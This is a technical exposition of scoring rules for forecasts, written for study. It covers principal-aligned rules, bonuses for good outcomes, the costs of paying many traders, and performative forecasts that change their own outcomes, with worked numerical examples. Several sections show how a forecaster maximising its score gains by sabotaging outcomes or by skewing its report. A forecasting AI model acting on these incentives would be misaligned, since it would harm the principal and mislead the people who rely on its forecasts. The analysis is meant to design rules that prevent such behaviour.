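Moving from x to p leaves the principal's mean utility unchanged and raises the forecaster's expected score. Shifting p slightly towards the worst outcome then brings mean utility below its level at x. If the shift is small enough, the value of G at the new distribution is still above G(x), because a convex function is continuous in the interior of its domain. The forecaster therefore gets a higher expected score by moving from x to a distribution with lower mean utility.

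The line through x can be arbitrarily short, so small shifts are enough here too. Since x was also arbitrary, a forecaster under a strictly proper rule can profit by planning some small harmful change whenever every outcome is possible.

A forecaster can have no stake in the outcome after reporting and still gain by planning harm beforehand. A common version of the quadratic rule for three outcomes pays 2r(i) minus the sum of the squared probabilities in the report, where r(i) is the probability the report gave to outcome i. After a report of one third for each outcome, it pays one third whatever happens. A forecaster who begins with the same even chances, plans to make the project fail and reports certain failure earns 1 instead of one third, while the manager loses 1 in mean utility.

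This second proof also covers harm after the report, because a rule that never rewards unplanned harm never rewards planned harm either. Suppose a planner turns q into q′ and reports q′. If the rule is aligned after the report, the planner would have earned at least as much by reporting q′ and leaving q unchanged. With q unchanged, honestly reporting q would have earned at least as much as reporting q′.

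### Adding a bonus for good outcomes

A natural response is to keep a strictly proper rule and pay the forecaster extra when things go well. Let the bonus be β for each unit of the principal's utility, so that the payment for outcome i becomes S(r,i) + β · u(i). As with two outcomes, honest reporting stays strictly optimal, and the honest score becomes

G(q) + β · m(q)

For the three-outcome quadratic rule, G(q) is the sum of the squared probabilities. (With two outcomes, this is twice the earlier quadratic rule, minus 1.) The coin toss has G = 0.5, and the certain delay has G = 1. Without a bonus, a forecaster who can turn the coin toss into a delay gains 0.5, and the manager loses nothing.

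Both situations have a mean utility of 1, so a bonus of 10 per unit of utility adds 10 to each score and leaves the gap of 0.5 in place. This gap lets the forecaster do some harm and still raise its score. Suppose it changes the coin toss into (0.04, 0.96, 0), a near-certain delay with a small chance of failure and no chance of success. The sum of squares is 0.0016 + 0.9216 = 0.9232, so the quadratic part of the score rises by 0.4232. Mean utility falls from 1 to 0.96, which lowers the bonus by 0.4, so the total score rises by 0.0232.

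The bonus fails after the report as well. The table gives the payments for two reports.

| Report | Bonus per unit | Failure | Delay | Success | Halfway between failure and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 10 | −1 | 11 | 19 | 9 |

If the rule were principal-aligned, the payment for delay would equal the figure in the last column. The bonus changes the slope of the graph of payments against utility, but it cannot remove the bend at delay.

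Suppose a forecaster has reported that a delay is certain, then learns that the project now has a 58% chance of success and a 42% chance of failure. The forecaster's expected payment is now 0.58 × 19 − 0.42 × 1 = 10.6. If it forces a delay, it receives 11, a gain of 0.4, while the manager's mean utility falls from 1.16 to 1.

The bend is in the opposite direction after a report of (0.5, 0, 0.5). If the forecaster then learns that a delay is certain, its expected score is 9.5. It could raise that to 9.7 by replacing the delay with a gamble that succeeds 46% of the time and fails 54% of the time, but this would lower the manager's mean utility from 1 to 0.92.

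### How much harm a bonus leaves

A larger bonus does reduce the size of the harms that pay. Suppose a planned change lowers mean utility by some amount L and still raises the expected score. The forecaster loses βL in bonus, so its gain in G must be larger than βL. That gain can never exceed the full range of G, the gap between its highest and lowest values. Therefore

L < (highest G − lowest G) / β

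For the three-outcome quadratic rule, G ranges from one third, when all three outcomes are equally likely, to 1, when one outcome is certain. The limit on L is therefore 2/(3β), or about 0.067 when the bonus β is 10.

This limit is close to the true value. Suppose the project starts at roughly (0.303, 0.333, 0.363), where mean utility is 1.06 and G is about 0.335. Making delay certain raises G by about 0.665 and lowers the bonus by 0.6, so the forecaster gains about 0.065 by causing a harm of 0.06.

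No bonus brings the limit to zero. Adding β · m(q) to G tilts the bowl but leaves it strictly convex, so the second proof applies for every β. In the example, moving from the coin toss to (ε, 1 − ε, 0) lowers mean utility by ε and changes the expected score by

0.5 − (β + 2)ε + 2ε²

This is positive whenever ε is at most 0.5/(β + 2). With a bonus of 1,000, a forecaster can still profit from a harm of 0.0004.

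After the report, the relevant range is the widest gap between the payments that the original rule attaches to a single report. Under the quadratic rule this gap is 2 (third row of the table of payments), so the limit on rewarded harm is 2/β, three times the limit for planned harm. A forecaster who has forecast a delay with certainty faces a heavy penalty if it doesn't happen, and so will give up more of its bonus to cause the delay. A planner can avoid much of that penalty by changing the report.

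| Bonus per unit of utility | Bonus for success minus bonus for failure | Rewarded harm if planned, less than | Rewarded harm after the report, less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0067 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00067 | 0.002 |

The second column shows how large a part of the payment the bonus becomes. In every row, a forecaster can lose up to two thirds by reporting even chances when one outcome is certain.

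Under the logarithmic rule with three outcomes, G runs only from −ln 3, about −1.10, to 0, so a bonus still limits planned harm. But the payments for a single report have no lower limit, as with two outcomes. A forecaster who gave an outcome a probability close enough to zero will do almost anything to prevent it, even if that outcome is a success. No fixed bonus therefore limits the harm a forecaster can profit from after reporting.

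A finite bonus can remove the reward for harm completely if every harmful action available to the forecaster lowers mean utility by at least some minimum amount. If that minimum is 0.1, for example, a bonus of 20 per unit of utility is enough under the quadratic rule to make all of these actions unprofitable, whether the forecaster plans them before reporting or decides on them afterwards. Tossing a coin to decide whether to do the harm doesn't help the forecaster. If it does this after reporting, a half chance of an unprofitable action brings half the loss. If it plans to do this before reporting, the mixture of the two distributions never pays more than the better-paid of the two, because G with the bonus added is convex.

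Boeken and colleagues use a similar gap for conditional forecasts. If the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two of its actions differ by at least Δ, it can set the forecaster's reward to the utility the principal obtains plus a strictly proper score for the forecast about the chosen action, scaled so that the score's size stays within a bound set by Δ. The forecaster then has a reason to be accurate about the chosen action, but can't gain enough from accuracy to justify steering the principal towards a worse action.

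## Special cases where both aims can be met, and their price

The impossibility theorem assumes at least three outcomes, a forecaster who can shift probability in any direction for free, and a principal with one known utility function. Many forecasting jobs don't meet all of these assumptions. For example, a company may only want to know whether a product will ship by Friday, and the employee it asks may be able to break the product but not to finish it alone. In cases like these, a strictly proper rule can be principal-aligned, though the principal usually has to pay extra for good outcomes.

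### Two outcomes

When only two outcomes are possible, causing harm always means making the good outcome less likely. A rule is therefore principal-aligned exactly when G never falls as the good outcome becomes more likely. A strictly convex curve can meet this condition, as the right-hand half of a bowl does.

The quadratic rule fails the test because its G falls from 1 to 0.75 between q = 0 and q = 0.5. Adding 1 to the payment for the good outcome repairs it:

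S(r,1) = 2 − (1 − r)²

S(r,0) = 1 − r²

The forecaster's stake in the good outcome rises from 2r − 1 to 2r, which is never negative. The expected score for an honest report becomes G(q) = 1 + q², which increases from 1 to 2 as q goes from 0 to 1. A false report still lowers the expected score by (r − q)², so the rule remains strictly proper.

The employee who reported a 0.2 chance of release and then found the product finished now receives 1.36 if it ships and 0.96 if it doesn't. Spoiling the release would therefore lose the employee 0.4, whereas it gained 0.6 under the original rule. The payment also rewards an employee for helping the product ship, as Shi and colleagues note of aligned rules generally.

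A bonus below 1 still lets a forecaster gain from failure after some reports. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, the stake is 2r − 0.5, so a forecaster who has reported less than 0.25 gains from failure. For any rule, the bonus must be at least the largest amount by which the failure payment exceeds the success payment across all possible reports.

The principal can also create the same incentives by deducting 1 from the payment when the project fails. The payments are then 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, and an honest forecaster expects q², which is never negative. The most the principal can pay is 1, as under the original rule. However, a forecaster who said 0.9 owes 0.81 if the project fails. Whether alignment costs the principal anything therefore depends partly on whether it can collect money from its forecasters, which employers generally find difficult.

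### The logarithmic rule

No finite bonus can fix the logarithmic rule. The forecaster's stake in the good outcome has no lower limit, so whatever bonus the principal offers, a low enough report makes that stake negative enough to outweigh it.

The principal can instead limit the reports it accepts. If reports must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the stake is never below about −4.6, and a bonus of 4.6 is enough. The bonus needed rises to about 6.9 if forecasters may go as low as 0.001, and falls to about 2.9 if they may go no lower than 0.05. Shi and colleagues suggest this kind of limit for any rule with unbounded payments.

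The limit discards some information, since forecasters who believe 0.002 and 0.009 will both report 0.01, the nearest permitted value. But only the lower limit matters for alignment. Near the top of the range the stake is large and positive, so a forecaster who has called a good outcome almost certain loses heavily if there is a disaster. A principal worried about a rare disaster can therefore let forecasters report 0.999 or 0.9999, where it most needs precision.

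Without a limit on reports, a bonus of 4.6 for success still deters some planned harm. A planner who can guarantee failure gains from doing so only if the chance of success was below about 2.7% to begin with. The bonus is much less effective against harm done after the report. If a forecaster reports 0.0001 and then discovers that success is certain, success would lower their score by about 9.2 compared with failure. The bonus offsets only 4.6 of that, so they gain about 4.6 by wrecking the project.

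### Forecasters who can only make things worse

With three or more outcomes, some harmful changes remain profitable however large the bonus is, but they all require the forecaster to improve some outcomes as well as worsen others. In the failure, delay and success example, replacing a gamble between success and failure with a guaranteed delay meant preventing some successes and also rescuing some failures. Many people who could prevent a success could not rescue a failure.

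If the forecaster can only move probability from better outcomes to worse ones, the payments need not be linear in utility. They only need to never fall from failure to delay to success. Under the three-outcome quadratic rule, the payments for a single report never differ by more than 2, so adding a bonus of 2 per unit of utility is enough to meet this condition, and the rule remains strictly proper. After a report of certain delay, the payments with this bonus are −1 for failure, 3 for delay and 3 for success. The forecaster gains nothing by turning a success into a delay and loses 4 by turning either into a failure.

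The manager can set this bonus without knowing how much a delay is worth. Any manager who ranks success above delay and delay above failure can pay an extra 2 for a delay and 4 for a success, because each available action makes things worse under any utility function with that ranking.

Forecasters with somewhat wider powers need a larger bonus. A bonus of 20 per unit of utility was enough when every harmful action reduced the manager's utility by at least 0.1. It is also enough when actions can be arbitrarily small, as long as each reduces utility by at least 0.1 per unit of probability it moves. As that rate approaches zero, the necessary bonus grows without limit, and the impossibility theorem applies again.

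Shi and colleagues prove a general version for any bounded proper rule. Their condition can be shown on the triangle of possible forecasts, where each harmful action is an arrow from the old distribution to the new one. If all the arrows, wherever they start, point within a single cone narrower than half the plane, the principal can align the rule by adding a fixed bonus or charge to each outcome. When forecasters can do anything, the arrows fill the half of the plane on the side of lower utility. Some of them run almost parallel to the lines of equal mean utility, so the expected bonus hardly changes along them.

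In practice, it is hard to be sure about the cone. An employee who "can only delay" a project may also be able to replace a dependable supplier with a cheap and erratic one, which makes success and failure both more likely. A principal who overlooked this would have set the bonus too low.

### Actions that cost something

If every action that changes the outcome requires at least some known amount of effort or risk from the forecaster, the principal can remove the temptation to act by paying less.

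Under the two-outcome quadratic rule with no bonus, the most an employee can add to their score by changing the outcome after reporting is a full score, when they reported 0 and success was otherwise certain. If any sabotage would harm the employee by the equivalent of at least $50, and a full score is worth $50 or less, sabotage never benefits them overall. The same approach works with any number of outcomes, as long as the payments are bounded. It doesn't work for the logarithmic rule with unrestricted reports, because its payments stay unbounded however much they are scaled down.

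Having the forecaster report only after handing over the work also helps. They can still plan harm beforehand, but under this rule planning harm raises the expected score by at most 0.25, the gap between the highest and lowest values of G. A full score could then be worth up to $200.

Research on markets offers some support for relying on costs. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, studied two traders, Alice and Bob, who can each influence the event they trade on. Earlier models assumed that working hard on a project costs Alice no more than loafing. Di and colleagues let the costs differ and found that the market gives the traders the right incentives, whatever its initial estimate, as long as the costs stay within a certain range.

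Scaling payments down also reduces the reward for gathering information. Imagine a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and could do research that would move the estimate to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The research raises the expected quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.84. If a full score is worth $100, the gain is $9. If it is worth $50, the gain is $4.50, and a forecaster whose research time is worth $6 will skip the research and honestly report 0.5. Ronen and Wahrmann (2005) warn that mechanisms which ask for costly information may need very high rewards, which scaling down rules out.

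A bonus doesn't have this drawback. The estimates after research average out to the estimate before it, so the bonus adds the same expected amount whether or not the forecaster does the research, and the $9 doesn't change.

A principal that must scale down its payments can also choose its rule more carefully. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper rules that most increase a forecaster's payoff for making an effort, and finds that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from the best. Suppose a rule pays 1 for a report on the right side of one half and 0 otherwise. The research above then raises the forecaster's expected payment from 0.5 to 0.8, more than three times the increase under the quadratic rule, while the most that sabotage can gain is the same under both rules. If a full score pays $50, the research raises the expected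 payment by $15.

That rule is not strictly proper, but the principal can average it with the quadratic rule. Giving the quadratic rule a weight of one tenth makes the average strictly proper and leaves the research worth about $14. The improvement depends on knowing the forecaster's initial estimate. If research would move the estimate from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95, the right-side-of-half rule pays nothing for the research, because both new estimates are still above one half.

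### When the principal is unsure of its utility

A manager may not know how bad a delay would be. Suppose failure is worth 0, success is worth 2, and a delay is worth either 1 or 2. The candidate utilities for failure, delay and success are then (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 2). The manager has to decide whether to count a change as harm only if it is worse under both candidates, or if it is worse under at least one.

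Shi and colleagues adopt the narrower definition, under which harm means worse under every candidate. The manager can then learn much more. Write m₁ and m₂ for the mean utilities under the two candidates, and choose

G = m₁² + m₂²

Because neither mean can be negative, G falls whenever both means fall, so the rule never rewards harm in this sense. G is also strictly convex, because the two means determine the whole distribution. The chance of a delay is m₂ − m₁, and the chance of success is m₁ − m₂/2. The rule is therefore strictly proper and principal-aligned with three outcomes and no limit on the forecaster's actions.

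This rule separates the two forecasts that an aligned rule could not separate when delay was known to be worth 1. An even chance of success or failure gives m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 1, and a certain delay gives m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 2. A forecaster who believes delay is certain but reports an even chance of success or failure expects a score of 4, instead of the 5 expected from an honest report.

The theorem still holds here because the manager has agreed to call fewer things harmful. If the forecaster replaces the coin toss with a 96% chance of delay and a 4% chance of failure, its honest score rises from 2 to about 4.6. If a delay turns out to be worth 1, the forecaster has been well rewarded for lowering the manager's mean utility by 0.04. This change doesn't count as harmful under the definition because it would have been an improvement if a delay had been worth 2. A principal could always make a rule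 look aligned by adding implausible candidates to its list, so the result is useful only if the candidates are plausible.

Two candidates are enough for three outcomes if they differ in how they value delay relative to the other two outcomes. With ten outcomes, a rule built from mean utilities in this way needs nine suitably different candidates to recover the full distribution. With fewer candidates, it elicits only one mean utility for each.

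A cautious manager would prefer the broader definition, under which a change is harmful if it is worse under any candidate. With no limit on actions, nothing can then be elicited, because the payments cannot depend on the outcome. This is true of the example where a delay is worth 1 or 1.5, and of any two candidates unless they differ only in scale. Shi and colleagues set the broader definition aside in a footnote for this reason.

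With only two outcomes, uncertainty matters only if the candidates disagree about which outcome is better. If they agree, the repaired quadratic rule works under either definition. If they disagree, nothing counts as harm under the narrower definition, so every rule is allowed. The broader definition allows only a fixed fee.

### Paying many forecasters

Paying a bonus to every forecaster may be too expensive when there are many of them. Principals like the market scoring rule because its cost doesn't grow with the number of traders. Almost all the payments cancel, so the principal pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. Under the two-outcome quadratic rule, that difference is at most 1.

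Suppose ten traders could each sabotage the project. A trader who moves the market's forecast from p to r has a stake of 2(r − p) in success. This stake is lowest, at −2, when the trader moves the forecast from 1 to 0. To ensure that nobody gains from failure, the principal can promise each trader a bonus of 2 if the project succeeds. The bonuses add up, so if it succeeds, the principal owes 20 on top of a subsidy of at most 1.

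This example illustrates the "overpayment" theorem of Shi and colleagues but does not prove it, because another design might be cheaper. The theorem covers any mechanism in which each forecaster reports once, honest reporting is optimal, and an honest forecaster never expects to lose money by taking part. The mechanism must also discourage laziness by some amount c, meaning that no dummy report is always within c of the best expected payment. If such a mechanism is principal-aligned, the principal must be ready to pay at least c for each forecaster, or cn for n of them. Without alignment, a market scoring rule can meet the same requirements for c in total.

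The two-outcome proof starts with a lazy trader who always reports that success is almost impossible. When the project is sure to fail, this report is nearly perfect and loses almost nothing compared with an honest one. The rule can therefore discourage the lazy report only by making an honest forecast earn at least c more than it when success is certain. An ordinary market does this by making traders who bet on failure lose money when the project succeeds. An aligned rule can't pay less for success than for failure, and it must give an honest pessimist at least zero on average, so the lazy report earns at least zero when the project succeeds. An honest forecast of certain success must then earn at least c. If n traders all make that forecast, the principal owes at least cn.

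The table compares four ways of paying ten traders. Each discourages laziness by at least 0.25, and the market starts from a forecast of 0.5.

| Design | Principal-aligned? | Strictly proper? | Most the principal can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic market scoring rule | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| The same, plus a bonus of 2 per trader | Yes | Yes | 20.25 |
| A separate score for each trader: 2r − r² for success, −r² for failure | Yes | Yes | 10 |
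| An optional even bet of 0.25 on success for each trader | Yes | No | 2.5 |

The even bet reaches the theorem's minimum of 2.5, which is ten times the cost of the ordinary market. It reveals only whether each trader thinks success is more likely than not.

According to Chen and Pennock, the extra cost arises because the principal has to make the desired outcome worth more to each trader than anything that trader could earn in the market by manipulating the outcome. The principal can't split a single payment of this size among the traders, since any one of them might be the saboteur.

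Limiting what traders can do reduces the cost per trader, but the total cost still grows with the number of traders. Shi and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for restricted actions and uncertain utility. It requires every false report to cost the trader some amount that depends only on how false the report is. If false reports cost as much as under the quadratic rule, and a trader can lower the chance of success by at most 0.2, the aligned market must pay at least 0.01 per trader. The minimum for ten traders is therefore 0.1, which is less than the ordinary market's subsidy. With more than 25 traders, the aligned market must cost more than the ordinary one.

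The principal can avoid the extra cost by giving up strictness and asking only about something the traders' harmful actions don't affect. Suppose the only available sabotage turns success into failure and doesn't change the chance of delay. Then an ordinary market on whether the project will be delayed never rewards the sabotage, and the subsidy doesn't grow with the number of traders. But this market gives the manager no information about whether the project will succeed or fail if it isn't delayed, which is probably what they most want to know.

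Shi and colleagues conclude that letting people join an aligned market freely may be impractical, since some would join only to collect the subsidy. In July 2003 the US Department of Defense dropped a plan for prediction markets to guide policy after an uproar over the possibility of betting on terrorist attacks. An aligned version open to the public would have had to reward every participant for each period without an attack, including the great majority who knew nothing about terrorism. An in-house market may be affordable because it has a limited number of traders.

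### Shares as a bonus

Sometimes the forecaster already has a reason to want the good outcome, so the principal doesn't have to supply one. If a full quadratic score is worth $100 and an employee's shares in the company will gain at least $100 when the product ships, the shares can replace the bonus. In an in-house market, where a trader's stake can be twice as large, the shares would have to gain $200. Many technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an in-house market may be aligned at no extra cost.

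This depends on the employee keeping the shares, since someone who plans to sabotage a release can sell them first. It also depends on the employee having a stake in the outcome but not in the forecast. Shi and colleagues assume that a manager who sees a forecast of early release won't later punish the employee because the product was late. An employee who expects to be punished this way will forecast a late release whatever they believe.

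A stake in the outcome causes a different problem when the forecaster dislikes risk. Someone with shares in the company is better off if the product ships. They can insure themselves against it not shipping by understating the chance that it will, because a lower report increases their forecasting payment if the product doesn't ship and reduces it if it does.

Suppose a forecaster finds each doubling of their wealth equally valuable, a common way to model dislike of risk. They believe the chance of release is 0.5, and their shares will gain $100 if it happens. If a full score is worth $100 and they have no other wealth, their best report is about 0.36. With $1,000 of other wealth, it is about 0.48. Without the shares, they would report 0.5 in both cases. A cash bonus from the principal has the same effect as the shares, so with a bonus the forecaster will still report honestly only if they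 are neutral about risk or the sums are small compared with their wealth.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, studied these biases with theory and experiments. They examined the effects of larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge by taking a further action. Their theory covers all proper rules and all risk-averse forecasters. They found complex distortions, which led them to doubt that proper rules recover truthful beliefs in general economic settings. Raising payments to encourage effort can therefore make the reports worse.

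Risk aversion affects honesty more than alignment. With two outcomes, an aligned rule pays at least as much for success as for failure after every report, so anyone who prefers more money to less has no reason to cause failure, whatever their attitude to risk. The same is true with three outcomes if the forecaster can only make things worse. A risk-averse employee with a large enough bonus may misstate the forecast, but won't gain by breaking the product.

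Paying forecasters in lottery tickets can restore honesty. The score, including any bonus, sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers winning to losing will want the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk, so the honest report is best again. This fails if the forecaster owns shares, because a risk-averse forecaster values the prize more when the shares have done badly and so still has a reason to understate the chance of success. A principal that expects its forecasters to be risk-averse may therefore do better to pay them the bonus in tickets than to rely on the shares they already own.

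## When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A forecaster with no access to an event can still change it, because people react to the forecasts they read. A forecast that changes the outcome in this way is called performative. The principal cannot prevent this by forbidding sabotage, because the forecaster has done nothing except make a forecast.

### Response functions and fixed points

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that petrol stations will run dry next week. Some readers fill their tanks when the number is high, which makes a shortage more likely. If the paper published 0, the chance of a shortage would be 24%, and every ten percentage points in the forecast add two points to that. After a forecast of r, the true probability is

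f(r) = 0.24 + 0.2r

A response function, such as f, gives the true probability of the outcome after each possible forecast is made. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the forecaster knows f and the principal doesn't. A forecaster who is unsure how readers will react can average over the possibilities, and the average is also a response function. If nobody reacts, f is constant and McCarthy's assumption holds.

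An honest forecast is now one that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that f(r) = r. In the petrol example, the only fixed point is 0.30, since 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. A forecast of 0.50 would be wrong, because publishing it would make the chance of a shortage 34%.

With two outcomes, a continuous response function f always has a fixed point, because its graph must meet the diagonal. If the slope of f is always below 1 in size, there is exactly one fixed point. Both facts extend to any number of outcomes. The steepest slope of f, written L, measures how much influence the forecast has. In the petrol example L is 0.2, so readers always dampen the forecaster's errors.

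### Why the honest forecast loses

The quadratic rule rewards a dishonest forecast in this case, even though the forecast only weakly influences the outcome and there is a single honest answer. The expected score is now G at the true probability f(r), minus the squared gap between the forecast r and f(r).

| Report r | True probability f(r) | G at the true probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
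|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.7824 | 0.0064 | 0.7760 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.7900 | 0 | 0.7900 |
| 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.7941 | 0.0016 | 0.7925 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.7955 | 0.0028 | 0.7927 |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.7984 | 0.0064 | 0.7920 |
| 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.8076 | 0.0256 | 0.7820 |

The forecaster scores highest by reporting a shortage risk of about 0.233, but the true risk given that report is about 0.287. It therefore scores higher by understating the risk by more than five percentage points than by telling the truth.

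A forecaster who reports 0.30 has a stake of 2r − 1 = −0.4 in the shortage, so it scores higher if the shortage doesn't happen. Lowering the report by 0.01 lowers the chance of a shortage by 0.002, which is worth 0.0008. The loss from inaccuracy is only 0.000064, because it grows with the square of the error. Near a fixed point, a small lie therefore gains more than it loses, since the gain from moving the outcome is proportional to the lie. The forecaster keeps lowering the report until the next small step would lose as much through inaccuracy as it would gain by making a shortage less likely.

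For any smooth f and G with two outcomes, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r) / G″(r)

The left side is the error. On the right, f′ is the readers' reaction, G′ is the forecaster's stake in the event, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalizes small inaccuracies. The logarithmic rule penalizes them differently, so under it the best report in the petrol example is about 0.248 and the true probability is about 0.290.

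The formula also gives the effect of the bonus that made the two-outcome quadratic rule principal-aligned. Because a shortage is bad, the principal would add 1 to the payment whenever there is no shortage. This increases the forecaster's stake and leaves G″ unchanged, so the best report falls to about 0.067, while the true chance of a shortage is about 0.253. The bonus removes any reason to sabotage fuel deliveries, but it also makes the forecast much less accurate.

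A bonus in the opposite direction would restore honesty. If the principal paid an extra 0.4 when a shortage happened, the forecaster's stake would be zero at a report of 0.30, and 0.30 would be the best report. But the principal would be paying extra for shortages, and to choose the bonus it would have to know the fixed point, which is what it wanted the forecaster to provide.

### No strictly proper rule is exempt

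Changing the scoring rule cannot remove the problem for every audience. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some probability, an audience could react to forecasts in such a way that only this forecast would match the resulting probabilities, yet a different one would have a higher expected score.

The proof begins with an audience that makes every forecast come true, so f(r) = r. Every report is then honest, and the forecaster picks one with a high G. Because G is strictly convex, any given forecast has a lower G than some other forecast. Suppose the audience now pulls the true probability very slightly away from the report and towards the given forecast. The given forecast becomes the only fixed point, and so the only honest report, but the scores barely change, so the other forecast still scores higher.

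If the fixed point is 0.3 and the audience's response puts the true probability one tenth of the way from the report to 0.3, a report of 0.1 leads to a true probability of 0.12. Under the quadratic rule, this report has an expected score of 0.894, while the honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79.

The proof chooses an audience for each rule that makes the rule fail, so the rule might still work with real audiences. A further theorem addresses this by drawing the response function f at random. It assumes that the rule is twice differentiable, that f is smooth, and that the random process does not concentrate on any exact value or slope (technically, that the values of f and its slopes have a bounded joint density). Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability is a best report.

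This follows from the formula for the error. With two outcomes, an honest report can be best only if f′ is zero at that report, meaning that readers ignore small changes in the forecast, or if G′ is zero there, meaning that the fixed point is exactly at the minimum of G. A random smooth f has probability zero of meeting either condition.

The condition on the random process excludes flat response functions, such as the one for tomorrow's rain. The theorem also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which can be both honest and optimal. Where it does apply, the best report is almost never exactly honest, but it might be wrong by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so the size of the error needs separate treatment.

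### How wrong the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most the forecast's influence, L, times the ratio of G′ to G″, with corresponding quantities for more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, the quadratic rule's error is at most L times the distance from the report to one half, so it never exceeds L/2. The logarithmic rule's error is at most about 0.22L. In the petrol example, where L is 0.2, these limits are 10 and about 4.5 percentage points.

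The logarithmic rule can still do harm when events are rare, even though its limit is smaller. Suppose f(r) = 0.04 + 0.2r, which has its fixed point at 0.05. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's best report is 0, which makes the true chance 0.04. The logarithmic rule never rewards a report of 0 for a possible event, but the best report is still only about 0.027, which makes the true chance about 0.045. An insurer who relied on that forecast would charge a little over half the right price.

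A small gain in score can be enough to draw a forecaster into a large error. Suppose that a forecast of r makes the true chance of the event f(r) = 0.245 + 0.5r, so that the fixed point is 0.49. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best to report 0, which leaves a true chance of 24.5%. Its expected score is then 0.755, compared with 0.7501 for reporting 0.49. A forecaster that cared only about its score would report 0 for that small gain, though even a slight preference for honesty would be enough to prevent it.

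An accurate forecast can also be far from the fixed point. Suppose donors to a charity appeal give only if they expect it to reach its target. If the forecast r is at most 0.8, the true probability of success is 0.024 + 0.97r, and for higher forecasts it is 0.8. The only fixed point is 0.8. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the true probability falls to 0.024, so the report is nearly correct. Its expected quadratic score is 0.976, compared with 0.84 for the honest forecast of 0.8. Someone who later checked the forecaster's accuracy would find little fault with the report, even though it had ruined the appeal.

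When L is below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the petrol example, this limit is 0.053/0.8, or 0.067, which equals the gap between 0.233 and 0.30. For the charity, the divisor is 0.03, so the limit is about 33 times the error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that as L approaches 1, no strictly proper rule guarantees any limit on this distance beyond the trivial one.

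They also ran simulations to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and straight-line response functions, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. At steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, because the forecast then comes true mostly through the audience's response to it.

One simulation tested 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes, searching for the best report under the quadratic rule. Excluding 52 runs that took longer than two minutes left 948. The mean error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions, was 0.100. Shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of that size. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

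The error correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31) and somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41). This fits the formula, since a lopsided fixed point gives the forecaster a larger stake. The guaranteed limit was usually far above the actual error, with an average gap of 0.40.

These figures come from a toy model, not from data on real audiences. Each response function was a random matrix in which certainty about each outcome led to its own randomly chosen distribution. The figures show that errors of several percentage points can arise without a carefully constructed counterexample. We can't use them to estimate how wrong a published forecast of inflation or an election would be, because that depends on how strongly people react to it.

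### Small errors with two outcomes, but not with three

If the principal knows an upper bound on L, it can do better than the standard rules. The error depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, so the principal wants a G whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. For the exponential G(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. The principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a large enough K.

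For the petrol forecast, K = 20 limits the error to one percentage point: the best report is 0.3125 and the true probability is 0.3025. The forecaster benefits from shortages under this version, but the principal can reverse that by using e^(K(1−q)). The best report is then 0.2875 and the true probability is 0.2975. G now falls as a shortage becomes more likely, so the reversed rule is also principal-aligned. With two outcomes, a principal can therefore get a nearly honest forecast without rewarding sabotage, even when readers react.

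The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the true probability. Under the reversed rule with K = 20, a given misreport costs the forecaster about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is 0.25 as when it is 0.75. If it costs $1,000 at 0.25, it costs less than five cents at 0.75, and hardly anyone would bother to forecast carefully for so little.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a fixed L, the unevenness of every rule with this kind of guarantee must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The result applies even to probabilities between one quarter and three quarters, so the unevenness can't be confined to extreme probabilities.

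The lower limit on the unevenness is far below what the exponential rule produces. For L = 0.2 over that middle range, the limit places no restriction on the rule if the permitted error is one percentage point. If the permitted error is a tenth of a point, the penalty for the same small misreport must be at least 160 times as large at some probabilities as at others, whereas the exponential rule's ratio would be e^100. A less extreme rule may therefore exist for modest accuracy, but no rule can achieve very high accuracy with reasonably even penalties.

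With three outcomes, even uneven stakes can't make the error arbitrarily small for a given L above zero. No proper rule can get the error below a certain minimum, which shrinks only in proportion to L as L becomes small.

The reason is that with three outcomes, the forecast can move along a line of equal G. On the triangle of possible forecasts, these lines run round the bowl like contours on a map. The proof finds a nearly straight stretch of one contour, then constructs an audience for which moving the forecast along that stretch moves the true distribution towards higher G.

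The sideways forecast is wrong, because making it moves the true distribution uphill instead. But the contour is nearly straight, so the tangent plane at the sideways forecast slopes almost the same way as the one at the honest forecast. The payment at the uphill distribution is therefore higher than any nearly honest report could earn. With only two outcomes, the triangle becomes a line, which has no sideways direction.

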